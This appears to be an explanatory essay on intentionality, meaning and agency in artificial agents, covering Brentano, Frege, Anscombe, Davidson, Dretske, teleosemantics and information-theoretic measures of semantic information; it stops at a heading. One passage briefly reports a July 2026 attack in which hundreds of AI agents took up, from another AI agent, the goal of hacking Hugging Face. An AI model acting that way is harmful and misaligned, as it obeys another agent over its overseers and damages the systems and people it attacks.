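# Intentionality, Meaning and Intelligent Action in Artificial Agents

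## The notions involved and how they might fit together

Intentionality, as philosophers use the word, is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and so are a hope that the rain will stop and a sentence in a weather forecast. Philosophers who study intentionality ask what gives a state or a sentence this property, and whether anything other than a mind can have it. The philosophy of action is closely related, because people usually explain what someone does by what they believe and want, and beliefs and wants are about something. If a machine acts in this sense, it too must have states that are about its task.

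A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it is warm enough, and people readily say that it is trying to keep the room warm. A software assistant, asked to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon, buys a ticket for the wrong day. The assistant is a language agent, which is a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions) running in a loop with memory, tools and a task. Levine (2026) remarks in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Is either machine literally trying to do something, or is "trying" only a handy way of talking, as when someone says that water tries to find its own level?

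Levine, a mathematician, puts such systems on a single scale. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead, and a human being chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. Levine leaves open what increases along the scale, but he has a test that the thermostat fails. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. Each time the room gets colder, the thermostat switches the cooling on and makes it colder still. Something that was really trying to keep the room warm would presumably stop. The assistant may well cope better with change, such as an airline redesigning its booking page. That would make it more flexible than the thermostat, but it is still an open question whether such flexibility amounts to having a goal.

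### Being about something

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 proposed intentionality as the mark of the mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three theses in the passage where he proposes this: that mental states are directed towards things other than themselves, that those things have "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. If the last thesis is right, no machine has intentionality unless it has a mind. Scholars have debated the phrase "intentional inexistence", which could mean that the object of a thought exists inside the mind, that the object need not exist at all, or both.

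Either way it points at a real puzzle. Most relations need something at both ends: if Cleopatra kissed Caesar, then Cleopatra and Caesar both existed. But Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, and there was no fountain. Brentano came back to this in 1911 and observed that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, so that thinking is perhaps not a relation at all but something "quasi-relational". (Scholars still argue over whether he had changed his mind in the interval, as Uriah Kriegel notes in PhilPapers' *Brentano*.)

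The difficulty is sharper for true denials of existence. "Pegasus does not exist" is true, but if it is about Pegasus, it seems there must be a Pegasus. In 1905, Bertrand Russell treated the name as a disguised description. The sentence then means that there is no unique winged horse, which is true and is not about any particular animal. Alexius Meinong instead accepted that some objects do not exist, and a minority of philosophers have since developed versions of his view that avoid its worst consequences.

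The puzzle also arises outside myths. An assistant can spend ten minutes looking for a direct flight that no airline operates. Because the flight does not exist, no signal or causal trace from it can be what makes this a search for that flight.

A second puzzle concerns how a thought presents its object. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the prime minister, then Chirac kicked the prime minister, whatever anyone knew about it. The same kind of inference can fail for beliefs. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, but someone who has not learned this can, without being irrational, believe that Hesperus is shining while doubting that Phosphorus is. Gottlob Frege's solution of 1892 was to distinguish the thing a name refers to from the name's sense, which is the way it presents that thing. Her two thoughts have the same reference but different senses, which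 also explains how she can learn something when told that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Airlines create the same situation when they sell seats on one aircraft under two flight numbers. A traveller or an assistant can have one number on a list but not the other, even though both refer to the same aeroplane. So an account of content (what a state is about, and how it represents that thing to be) has to explain both which object a state represents and under what guise.

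Intentionality, the property of being about something, is easily confused with intention. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides later planning and conduct, and it is only one of many states that have intentionality. Beliefs, fears and loves have it too, and someone who believes that it will rain need not intend anything. The words are related, and "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of the mind as a bow aimed at a target. Past usage adds to the confusion, since Jeremy Bentham, according to Encyclopedia.com's article *Intentionality*, used the term to distinguish intentional actions from others. The distinction matters for the two machines because a thermostat might contain a state about the temperature and still intend nothing.

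Things without minds can also appear to be about something, as a written sentence can be about Lisbon. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to John Haugeland, John Searle and Jerry Fodor among others, is that sentences have only derived intentionality. On this view, sentences get their intentionality from people who use them to express thoughts, while the thoughts have original intentionality, which does not depend on an interpreter. Fodor also suggested that the brain has its own language, whose symbols may be the first bearers of original meaning. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection.

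The "20" on the thermostat's dial is a plain case of derived intentionality. The assistant is a harder case because it produces English. "I have booked your flight" has its English meaning whether or not the system means anything by it, so fluent output cannot by itself show that the system means anything. Levine accepts the old objection that software has no goals and that only the person operating it does, as applied to calculators and compilers, but he finds it increasingly useful to describe AI agents in terms of beliefs and goals. His claim is about what helps people predict such systems, and someone who believes that all machine meaning is derived could still accept it.

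### Matching the world and changing it

Beliefs and desires are both about things, but they relate to the world in opposite ways. Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference in 1957 with the example of a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he put in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Searle later called this difference "direction of fit" and applied it to mental states generally. Beliefs and perceptions are supposed to match the world, so when a belief and the facts disagree, the belief is mistaken. With desires and intentions, the world has to change to match them, so a person whose intention does not yet match the facts still has something to do.

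A system can therefore go wrong in its goal or in its representation of the world. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone, which could deliver a bomb if someone gave it a different goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. Either kind of fault could also result in a ticket for the wrong day.

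The two lists in Anscombe's example could be identical. Whether a list is an instruction or a record depends on whether people correct the action or the list when the two don't match. Similarly, in the mathematics that Levine takes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent's belief and goal are both probability distributions and differ only in how they are used. The belief is a distribution over possible states of the world, and the goal is a distribution *g* over the observations the agent would like to receive. Relative to the goal, the surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*), which is large when *g* gives *x* a low probability. When observations come in, the agent revises its belief but keeps *g* fixed, then acts to make its future observations less surprising relative to *g*. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature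 of 37 degrees is surprised by cold and puts on a coat.

By that measure, even the thermostat has something of each. Its sensor changes to match the room's temperature, while the room's temperature changes to match the dial's fixed setting. But Anscombe's distinction was about mistakes, and a difference in what changes and what stays fixed is not enough to make anything a mistake. If the sensor reads 17 degrees in a room at 22, the reading is wrong because an engineer made the sensor to report the temperature. Without the engineer and the householder, it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong.

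### Acting for a reason

Most philosophers start from a view of action that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces chiefly to Donald Davidson. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description and the agent's reasons explain it. A reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want a cream soda and know that Gus sells it, yet not have gone for that reason. Davidson argued in 1963 that only causation can distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had. The phrase "under some description" goes back to Anscombe. If someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, Davidson counts this as a single action with three descriptions. It is intentional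 under the first two but not the third, though alerting the burglar is still something the person did. Anscombe instead identified intentional action by a special sense of the question "Why?" and by the fact that people know what they are doing without having to observe it. Her work is the basis of the main rival to causal theories. Causal theorists also have to specify what kind of causation counts, since a desire can make someone so nervous that his hand slips, and the slip is not intentional even though the desire caused it.

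This is a demanding notion, and "agent" is often a weaker word. In everyday speech an agent is whatever makes something happen. Alvarez and Hyman note in *Agents and their Actions* that people say oxygen rusts iron and talk of cleaning agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest English example of the word comes from a 1471 treatise on alchemy. An older Stanford Encyclopedia entry on action places a spider's purposeful activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. By calling its product an "AI agent", a company claims only that the product makes things happen. Davidson's account also requires a belief and a desire with content of their own. It brings back the puzzle about guises, because the same purchase can be intentional as "booking the cheapest seat" and unintentional as "booking the wrong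 day".

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers also mean different things by "autonomy". In the weak sense, a system is autonomous if it runs without supervision. Levine uses "agentic" in roughly this way, for AI systems that can pursue a goal independently. The thermostat has a lot of weak autonomy, since it can run for years without attention, and the assistant has a fair amount. Strong autonomy means acting by norms or goals that arise from the system's own organisation. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025), a short conference paper, requires something close to this, namely that a system's processes maintain its structure through disturbances and are not entirely orchestrated by outsiders.

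A system can have a great deal of weak autonomy and no strong autonomy. Levine mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking the site. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. This counts against the idea that a machine's goals always come directly from its operator. But the goal still came from outside the agents, so this is not yet a case of strong autonomy.

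### Which comes first

The main dispute is over how these notions depend on one another. One argument treats representation as the most basic. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. To want a Tuesday flight to Lisbon, a traveller needs some state that stands for such a flight before she has a ticket, and perhaps before any seat is free. Davidson's picture also implies that desire requires representation, since a desire without content could not explain why she did one thing rather than another.

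The opposite argument begins from error. A representation can be wrong, and presumably a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to do something. Ruth Millikan, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gives the example of the heart, which is supposed to pump blood and may fail to, but is not about anything. So success and failure can exist without meaning, though meaning may depend on them.

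*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* builds on a similar thought. A system with feedback keeps some variable within bounds and fails when it leaves them, so failure can be defined without reference to content. Signals matter because of their role in regulation, and internal models come later, as tools for regulating better. The obvious objection is that every thermostat would then qualify, so the paper requires much more than feedback, including the ability to change with experience and enough internal variety to meet the disturbances the system encounters. Even so, it is inconsistent about the thermostat, first placing it at the bottom of its scale with an "extremely thin" aboutness and then excluding it. It is more definite about language models, which on its account lack the necessary regulation on their own but come closer to agency when their outputs feed into control of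 an environment, as the assistant's do. The paper gives a reason to think that success and failure can come before meaning, but it acknowledges that regulation is not enough for semantic content and leaves open how meaning would follow.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal". A heart has a goal in the sense that there is a standard it can fall short of. The traveller has a goal in the sense that she represents an end and works towards it. Goals like the heart's can exist without any representation, and goals like hers cannot. What remains in dispute is whether the heart's kind is needed to explain how representation is possible at all, or whether something else does that work. There are six main families of answer:

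- Accounts based on tracked information hold that a state is about whatever its condition reliably depends on, as a fuel gauge's needle depends on the level in the tank (a dependence that information theorists measure in bits, as mutual information).
- Functional accounts, or teleosemantics, hold that a state's content comes from the job that natural selection or learning gave it.
- For interpretationists, a system has beliefs and goals if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent, which is what Dennett calls the intentional stance.
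- The enactive approach finds the source of meaning in the activity by which a living or lifelike system keeps itself in existence, so that things matter to it because it could cease to be.
- Other philosophers ground original intentionality in conscious experience, and regard whatever an unconscious system has as borrowed or merely apparent.
- Finally, some place meaning in shared norms, so that to mean something is to take part in a practice whose members hold one another to what they say.

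## When information matters to the system that carries it

Accounts based on tracked information start from dependences like that of a fuel gauge's needle on the petrol in the tank. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 supplies a measure of how strong such dependences are. The mutual information between two variables *X* and *Y* is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

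*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

For every pair of values, the sum compares how often the pair occurs, *p*(*x*,*y*), with how often it would occur if the variables were independent, *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Suppose a tank is full or empty with equal probability and the gauge is always right. Only two pairs occur, each with probability one half, but each would have probability one quarter if the gauge and tank were independent. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the gauge carries one bit about the tank. A gauge that is right nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

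Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, and bits alone do not supply it. The formula treats *X* and *Y* alike, so the tank carries as much information about the gauge as the gauge carries about the tank, yet nobody thinks the petrol is about the needle. Correlations are also everywhere, and even the warmth of a stone carries information about how long the sun has been shining on it. Nor can a correlation be mistaken. If a mechanic wires the gauge backwards, so that it reads "full" whenever the tank is empty, every reading is wrong, but the mutual information is still one bit.

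### Dretske's proposal

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Shannon's measure is an average over everything a source might send, whereas Dretske wanted to know what a receiver can learn from a single signal. On his definition, a signal carries the information that the tank is empty if the probability that it is empty is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower without the signal. Dretske required certainty because, if 95 per cent were enough, a message could pass along a chain of people, each reliable enough to meet that standard, and end up little better than a guess.

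A signal of this kind still carries too much information. A signal that the tank is empty also carries the information that the tank is not full. Dretske took the content of a belief to be the most specific information that the state carries about its object, and he required the state to help control what the creature does.

This leaves error unexplained, because a signal that makes something certain cannot be false. Dretske answered that a state acquires its content during learning. While a teacher is correcting a child, some state in the child comes to occur only when the child sees a robin, and so comes to mean "robin". Later, a thrush in poor light may set off the same state, which still means "robin" and is now false. Critics replied that if a thrush could also have set it off during the lessons, the state only ever carried the information "robin or thrush". This is one form of the disjunction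 problem.

### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that causally affects whether the system persists. They wanted a definition that would apply to any physical system, whatever its origin, so they set aside teleosemantics, which bases meaning on a trait's evolutionary past. They also rejected the practice, common in economics, of assigning an agent a goal such as profit and treating information as meaningful if it helps the agent reach that goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal and not for the agent.

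Their method begins with some choices. A researcher divides the world into a system and its environment, picks a timescale *τ*, and specifies how likely the various combinations of system and environment are at the start. She also needs a viability function, which measures how well the system keeps itself in existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's states at time *τ*:

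*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

This number is high when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states, and low when it might be in any of many. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living one, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead. A system that no longer functions can also have a high number, because it can settle reliably into a state in which it does not work.

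Next the researcher scrambles the information. She keeps each state of the system and each state of the environment as common as before, but pairs them at random, so that their mutual information falls to zero. Then she lets both versions run until time *τ* and compares them. The difference is the viability value of the information:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three cases. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled a year later, so any information they carry about their fields has very little value. A hurricane, like an organism, needs a constant supply of energy, but moving it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air makes little difference to its condition an hour later. But if someone moves birds that have hidden food for the winter to random parts of the forest, their memories no longer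 match where the food is, and more of them die over a year.

Complete scrambling shows that some of the information matters without showing which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1,001 bits about its surroundings, one of which tells it which of two places contains food, while the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival. To find the useful bit, the researcher scrambles only part of the information, by treating certain states of the environment as if the system could not tell them apart. She tries every way of merging states. Among those that leave viability where it was, she picks the one that preserves the least mutual information. What remains is the amount of semantic information, *S*, and dividing it by the original total gives the semantic efficiency:

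*S* = the smallest *I*(merged) for which *V*(merged) = *V*(actual)

*η* = *S* / *I*(actual)

### Food in one of five places

In one example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places. Food lies in one of the five, each equally likely, and the agent starts with perfect information about which. It walks towards the place it has stored as its target and eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it dies. Because the stored target always matches the food's location, and all five locations are equally likely, the mutual information between target and location is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

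Much of this is more than the agent needs. From place 3 it can already reach food in places 2, 3 and 4, so it makes no difference which of the three it is. Suppose the researcher merges them. When the food is in place 2, the agent's target may now be 2, 3 or 4, but it eats straight away in any case. She cannot merge place 1 with them as well, because an agent that should go left for its food would sometimes stay put or go right, and starve. The best she can do is to leave three groups: place 1, the middle three, and place 5, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Information about which group contains the food amounts to

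(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits.

So 1.37 of the agent's 2.32 bits are semantic, and its efficiency is about 0.6. The method also defines the content of each internal state as the probabilities of the various environments given that state, after the useless distinctions are removed. By this definition, the content of a target of "2" is that the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, although the target seems to mean that the food is in place 2.

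The viability value of all the information is 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits of viability per bit of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this ratio with the minimum work physically required to acquire the information. These figures are less robust than the 1.37 bits of semantic information, because they depend on giving the dead state an entropy of 100 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose a high entropy because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. With 200 bits, the viability value would nearly double, but the amount of semantic information would stay the same.

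### A forager with a faulty sensor

The agent in the row starts with all its information. Most organisms have to gather theirs as they go, and for this Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state tells one about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state already tells:

*T* = *I*(*Y*ₜ ; *X*ₜ₊₁ | *X*ₜ)

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction, so a researcher can scramble the information flowing from the environment into the system without disturbing the information flowing back.

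Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied this version in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager crosses a square field at constant speed, burning fuel, while items of food appear at random and decay. It senses food up to 4 units away and collects any within 1 unit. When it senses an item, it turns towards it and travels in a straight line until it has eaten. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its average lifetime.

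Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by making the sensor unreliable about direction. At noise level *η*, the forager sets off at a random angle within 180*η* degrees on either side of the true one. Each sighting transfers log₂(1/*η*) bits, which is 0 bits at *η* = 1, when every direction is equally likely, and 3 bits at *η* = 1/8. At each of 200 noise levels, they ran 10,000 simulations in which the forager started with half a tank of fuel, and recorded how long it lived.

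Up to a certain level, noise made almost no difference. Beyond it, average lifetimes fell sharply. Geometry explains where the drop begins. As it moves, the forager sweeps up everything within its collection radius *r*, so a small error in its heading does no harm. For food at the edge of sensor range *R*, it can first miss when

sin(π*η*) = *r*/*R*.

With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, the critical noise level is about 0.08, which corresponds to an error of up to 14.5 degrees and about 3.6 bits of information per sighting. Each additional bit extends the forager's lifetime most around this point, which Sowinski and colleagues call the semantic threshold. The threshold stayed the same when they varied the speed or replaced straight-line searching with three other strategies.

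The result shows that the method works on something more complicated than a row of five places, but the threshold is finite only because a small loss of viability is treated as negligible. Even slight noise makes the forager's path a little longer and its life a little shorter, so the threshold does not strictly separate useful bits from useless ones. If viability had to stay exactly the same, as the 2018 definition requires, no noise would be acceptable and the amount of semantic information would be infinite, because an exact direction takes infinitely many bits to specify.

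The threshold also depends only on the two distances, not on how hard it is to stay alive. It marks the point at which the forager starts to miss food, whether or not this threatens its survival. How much the missed food matters depends on the environment. At the speed used in the main simulations, a forager that picks its directions completely at random still lives, by the paper's formula, for about 0.83 of the time that a full tank lasts. It starts with half a tank, so the rest of its energy comes from food it finds by chance. As its speed approaches an upper limit, at which each item of food provides enough energy to reach the next, even this forager lives effectively forever, and its sensor no longer improves its survival.

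### Bacteria, model planets and synthetic cells

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Semantic Information in MC* that the 2023 model is too simple, because it assumes that the forager always knows where the nearest food is. Their simulated bacterium senses only the number of nutrients in its immediate neighbourhood. If that number has fallen since the last step, or is zero, the bacterium tumbles in a random direction. Otherwise it keeps going. The source of the nutrients keeps moving, and the bacterium starves after 20 steps without food. Brand and colleagues found that the amount of information the bacterium can use depends strongly on its environment. In a later talk, summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), team member Maurizio Magarini reported that a bacterium does not need the greatest possible mutual information to survive best, and that viability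 follows transfer entropy more closely. This fits the theory, since a bacterium survives by responding to changes rather than by storing a picture of its surroundings.

Other simulations have produced thresholds too. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), reviewing this work in *The Physics of Life*, mention one in Daisy-World, a model planet where living things help regulate their environment. They also mention thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators, where the pattern of connections affects whether a threshold appears. Almost all the evidence so far comes from simulations. Bartlett and colleagues discuss laboratory experiments mainly as proposals, including one with simple self-copying molecules in a reactor under changing light.

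Synthetic cells, which chemists assemble from components such as lipids and proteins, are a natural candidate for this method, but they are not yet alive, so their survival cannot be measured. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* adapts the method by replacing survival with a task. In its scenario, a synthetic cell detects chemicals from its surroundings and responds by making a toxin that kills cancer cells. The relevant information is whatever the cell needs for this task. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition of semantic information to cover what a system needs either to achieve its goal or to maintain its existence.

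This may be useful engineering, but it brings back the externally assigned goal that Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid. In *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, Stano (2023) writes that when a designer builds a cell to carry out a fixed task and decides which signals it will respond to, those signals have a meaning for the designer.

### Meaning for whom?

Does replacing a task with survival make the meaning the system's own? Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They argue that it is still less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because one can define viability for anything from a rock to a galaxy, and because an agent must usually stay in existence to achieve anything else. They add that it may eventually be possible to derive the function from the system's dynamics, for example from the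 states that the system and its environment tend to settle into. Sowinski and colleagues go further and call viability endogenous, and Bartlett and colleagues describe it as emerging from the system's dynamics.

Both descriptions are partly right. The forager's own workings determine how long it lives, but Sowinski and colleagues chose lifetime as the measure of what counted. They could have run the same simulations and measured how far the forager travelled before stopping, and the scrambling would have worked just as well. The 2018 paper instead used negative entropy, which, as the paper acknowledges, does not even distinguish between remaining a human being and turning into a rhinoceros. The argument that survival serves nearly every other goal makes survival sensible to measure, but it does not show that survival is one of the system's own goals.

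The other choices also affect the result. The hurricane scored low because its possible surroundings were all warm seas. If they had included deserts, scrambling would have put some hurricanes over dry land, where they would have died out, and their information would have looked valuable. A honeybee that detects an intruder and stings it may die as a result, so the information can lower the bee's viability while raising the colony's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this dependence and expect researchers to choose boundaries and timescales that suit the system they study.

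If someone scrambles a thermostat's readings, the house becomes uncomfortable but the thermostat lasts just as long, so on this account the information hardly matters to the thermostat, though it may matter to the householder. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case, an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The device gathers the information, but the patient's survival depends on it. The booking assistant's information about dates has no effect on whether the assistant still exists ten minutes later. Over a year it might, if the company withdraws assistants that keep booking the wrong day.

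Survival also does not seem to explain a good deal of meaning. People think about Pegasus and prime numbers, for example, though doing so rarely helps them live longer. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, makes a related point about influential historical figures, whose ideas mattered more for their effects on the world than for their effect on human survival. He keeps the scrambling but measures how much it changes the future course of events. This measure covers more cases but loses the link with the system's own interests, since information can have large effects without benefiting the system that carries it.

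Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) define meaning in terms of an agent's predictive model, without reference to viability. In *Agentic Information Theory*, they consider an agent that only observes, using an internal model to predict what it will observe next. The meaning of an observation is the state it puts the model in, and the less probable that state is, the more meaning the observation has. In one of their examples, the agent sees a 1, which leads to a state with probability 2/3, so the degree of meaning is −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. Observations therefore have a definite role for the agent, but nothing need depend on how well it predicts, so on this account an observation can have meaning even for a system to which nothing matters.

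The scrambling test shows only that certain information affects whether a system lasts. This is a fact about the bird and its forest, regardless of who measures it. Whether the information also matters *to* the bird depends on why its survival should count as its own concern, which the enactive approach tries to explain.

### Measuring agency

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. A researcher could then search for agents automatically by trying different boundaries, timescales and starting conditions and keeping those that yield the most semantic information. This would make the choices less arbitrary, although the researcher would still have to supply the viability function.

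They leave open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information or its viability value, and the choice matters in their own models. In a variant of the five-place example, the agent walks away from its target instead of towards it. It starts with the same 2.32 bits of perfect information, and 1.37 bits are again semantic, because the amount of semantic information includes bits that lower viability as well as bits that raise it. But the viability value is now −13.7 bits, since the agent would do better with random information. The two agents therefore score equally on the amount of semantic information, but the one that avoids food scores below a rock on its value.

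Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of test in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, which sorts systems by how they process information. Class I systems only react, Class II systems have some memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change in response to what the system has done. Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The sorting is not always easy. The paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch between on and off, under Class II.

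The two tests can give different results. The simulated forager remembers whether it has a target, but its rules never change, so it is no higher than Class II. It therefore fails Kagan and colleagues' necessary condition for agency, however many bits it needs to stay alive. A system that rewrites its own rules without any effect on its survival would meet that condition but score zero on the measure of information needed for survival.

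### Harmful information and false content

Semantic information improves on two of the points where plain correlation falls short of meaning. It is asymmetric, because it counts only what affects the system's viability and not the environment's. Given suitable choices, it is also not everywhere, since the rock has hardly any. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim that it also allows for mistakes. On their view, a system misrepresents the world when its information has a negative viability value, that is, when it uses the information in a way that hurts its chances of survival.

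Their food-avoiding agent is a counterexample. It starves because it goes the wrong way, even though its stored target always matches the food's location. If that target represents where the food is, it does so correctly. The error is in the agent's response, like that of a person who reads a map correctly but walks in the wrong direction.

Information can also be false without being harmful. A forager with a slightly noisy sensor repeatedly sets off at the wrong angle, but collects food almost as quickly as it would without the noise. These errors would no longer count as errors if the sensor's signal meant only "roughly that way", much as a target of "2" turned out to mean "2, 3 or 4". But that reading makes the content as vague as the system's needs allow, which rules out any error too small to matter.

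A further difficulty is that viability value is an average over many cases, whereas mistakes happen one at a time. A bird may have an excellent memory overall and still search under the wrong tree on Tuesday. The 2018 paper does include a measure for single cases, which compares how often a particular internal state and a particular state of the environment occur together with how often they would by chance:

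*s*(*x*,*y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

The probabilities here are those that remain after the useless information is removed. The result is negative when the two occur together less often than they would by chance, as when the bird's memory points to one tree and the food is under another. A negative result is closer to a mistake than harm is, but it indicates an unusual combination. If a bird's memory were wrong about the same tree every autumn, the combination would be usual for that bird, and the measure would no longer detect it.

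## How an internal state represents something, rightly or wrongly

Any theory that explains meaning by causes has trouble with error. Suppose a state means whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), cats usually cause Joan to believe that there is a cat nearby, but one evening a small fox does. Since a fox can cause the state, the state must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan's belief is true. Anything else she might mistake for a cat would also become part of the meaning, so she could never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem, and Dretske's case of a thrush setting off the child's "robin" state raises it too. An earlier version of that entry points out that the problem goes beyond mistakes. When Mick talks about his childhood dog, Scott remembers his own childhood cat. Talk of a dog caused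 Scott's thought, but the thought is about a cat, and Scott has made no mistake.

One repair is to count only the causes that operate under the right conditions. Dretske proposed a version of this when he appealed to the child's lessons. But anyone who defends this repair has to specify those conditions without mentioning what the state means, since that is what the theory is supposed to explain.

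Teleosemantics appeals to functions to explain how an internal state can represent something wrongly, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, like a heart that does not pump. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. Learning can also supply functions, and neither process requires anyone to intend them. If a state has the function of corresponding to something in the world, it can be wrong when it doesn't.

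### The frog and the bead

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. When such a thing passes, a state of the frog's visual system makes its tongue dart out. Most of these things are flies, which are food. If an experimenter flicks a black bead past the frog, it snaps at that too. The frog has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though it gets nothing to eat.

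Saying that the state's job is to detect flies doesn't help much. Fodor imagined a pond in which all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at one is then exactly as useful as snapping at the other, and nothing in the frog's history favours either description of the job. In real ponds the two don't always coincide, but a difficulty remains. The mechanism helped ancestral frogs by responding to dark specks, which let them catch the specks, which fed them. Each of these steps helps explain why natural selection preserved the mechanism.

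### What the user of a signal needs

Millikan's answer, first set out in 1984, is to look at whatever uses the signal. On her theory, a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer, which selection or learning has fitted to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer, whose function is to feed the frog. The signal's content is whatever it had to correspond to in the past for the consumer to do this successfully and not by accident. That was food, since specks that were not food did nothing for the frog's ancestors. The state therefore means "food here now", and it is false when the bead triggers it.

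On Millikan's account, a signal doesn't have to be reliable to mean something. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The splash means danger as long as it accompanied danger often enough in the past for diving to benefit beavers. The account also covers signals that no animal has ever made. The angle of a honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar, and a dance at 42.5 degrees represents a direction even if no bee has danced at that angle, because it belongs to a system of dances in which angle corresponds to direction.

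Critics object that an animal's needs are a poor guide to what it perceives. A diseased fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a healthy one if a crow was nearby. If needs determine what the frog's internal state means, then perhaps it means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it isn't.

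The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines a more awkward case, in which a mutation gives colour-blind creatures called kimu an internal state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that live in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have met a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

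Karen Neander, who also bases content on function, concludes instead that the kimu represent red and the frog represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that selection cannot have favoured sensitivity to nutritional value, because frogs' eyes have never had it. On her account, a frog with a damaged brain that snaps at the experimenter's hand misrepresents it, but a healthy frog that snaps at a bead does not. She and Millikan disagree partly over what content should explain. Neander wants contents that suit a scientific explanation of how vision works, in which an animal registers surface features first, while Millikan's contents explain why snapping was useful.

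### States that learning recruits

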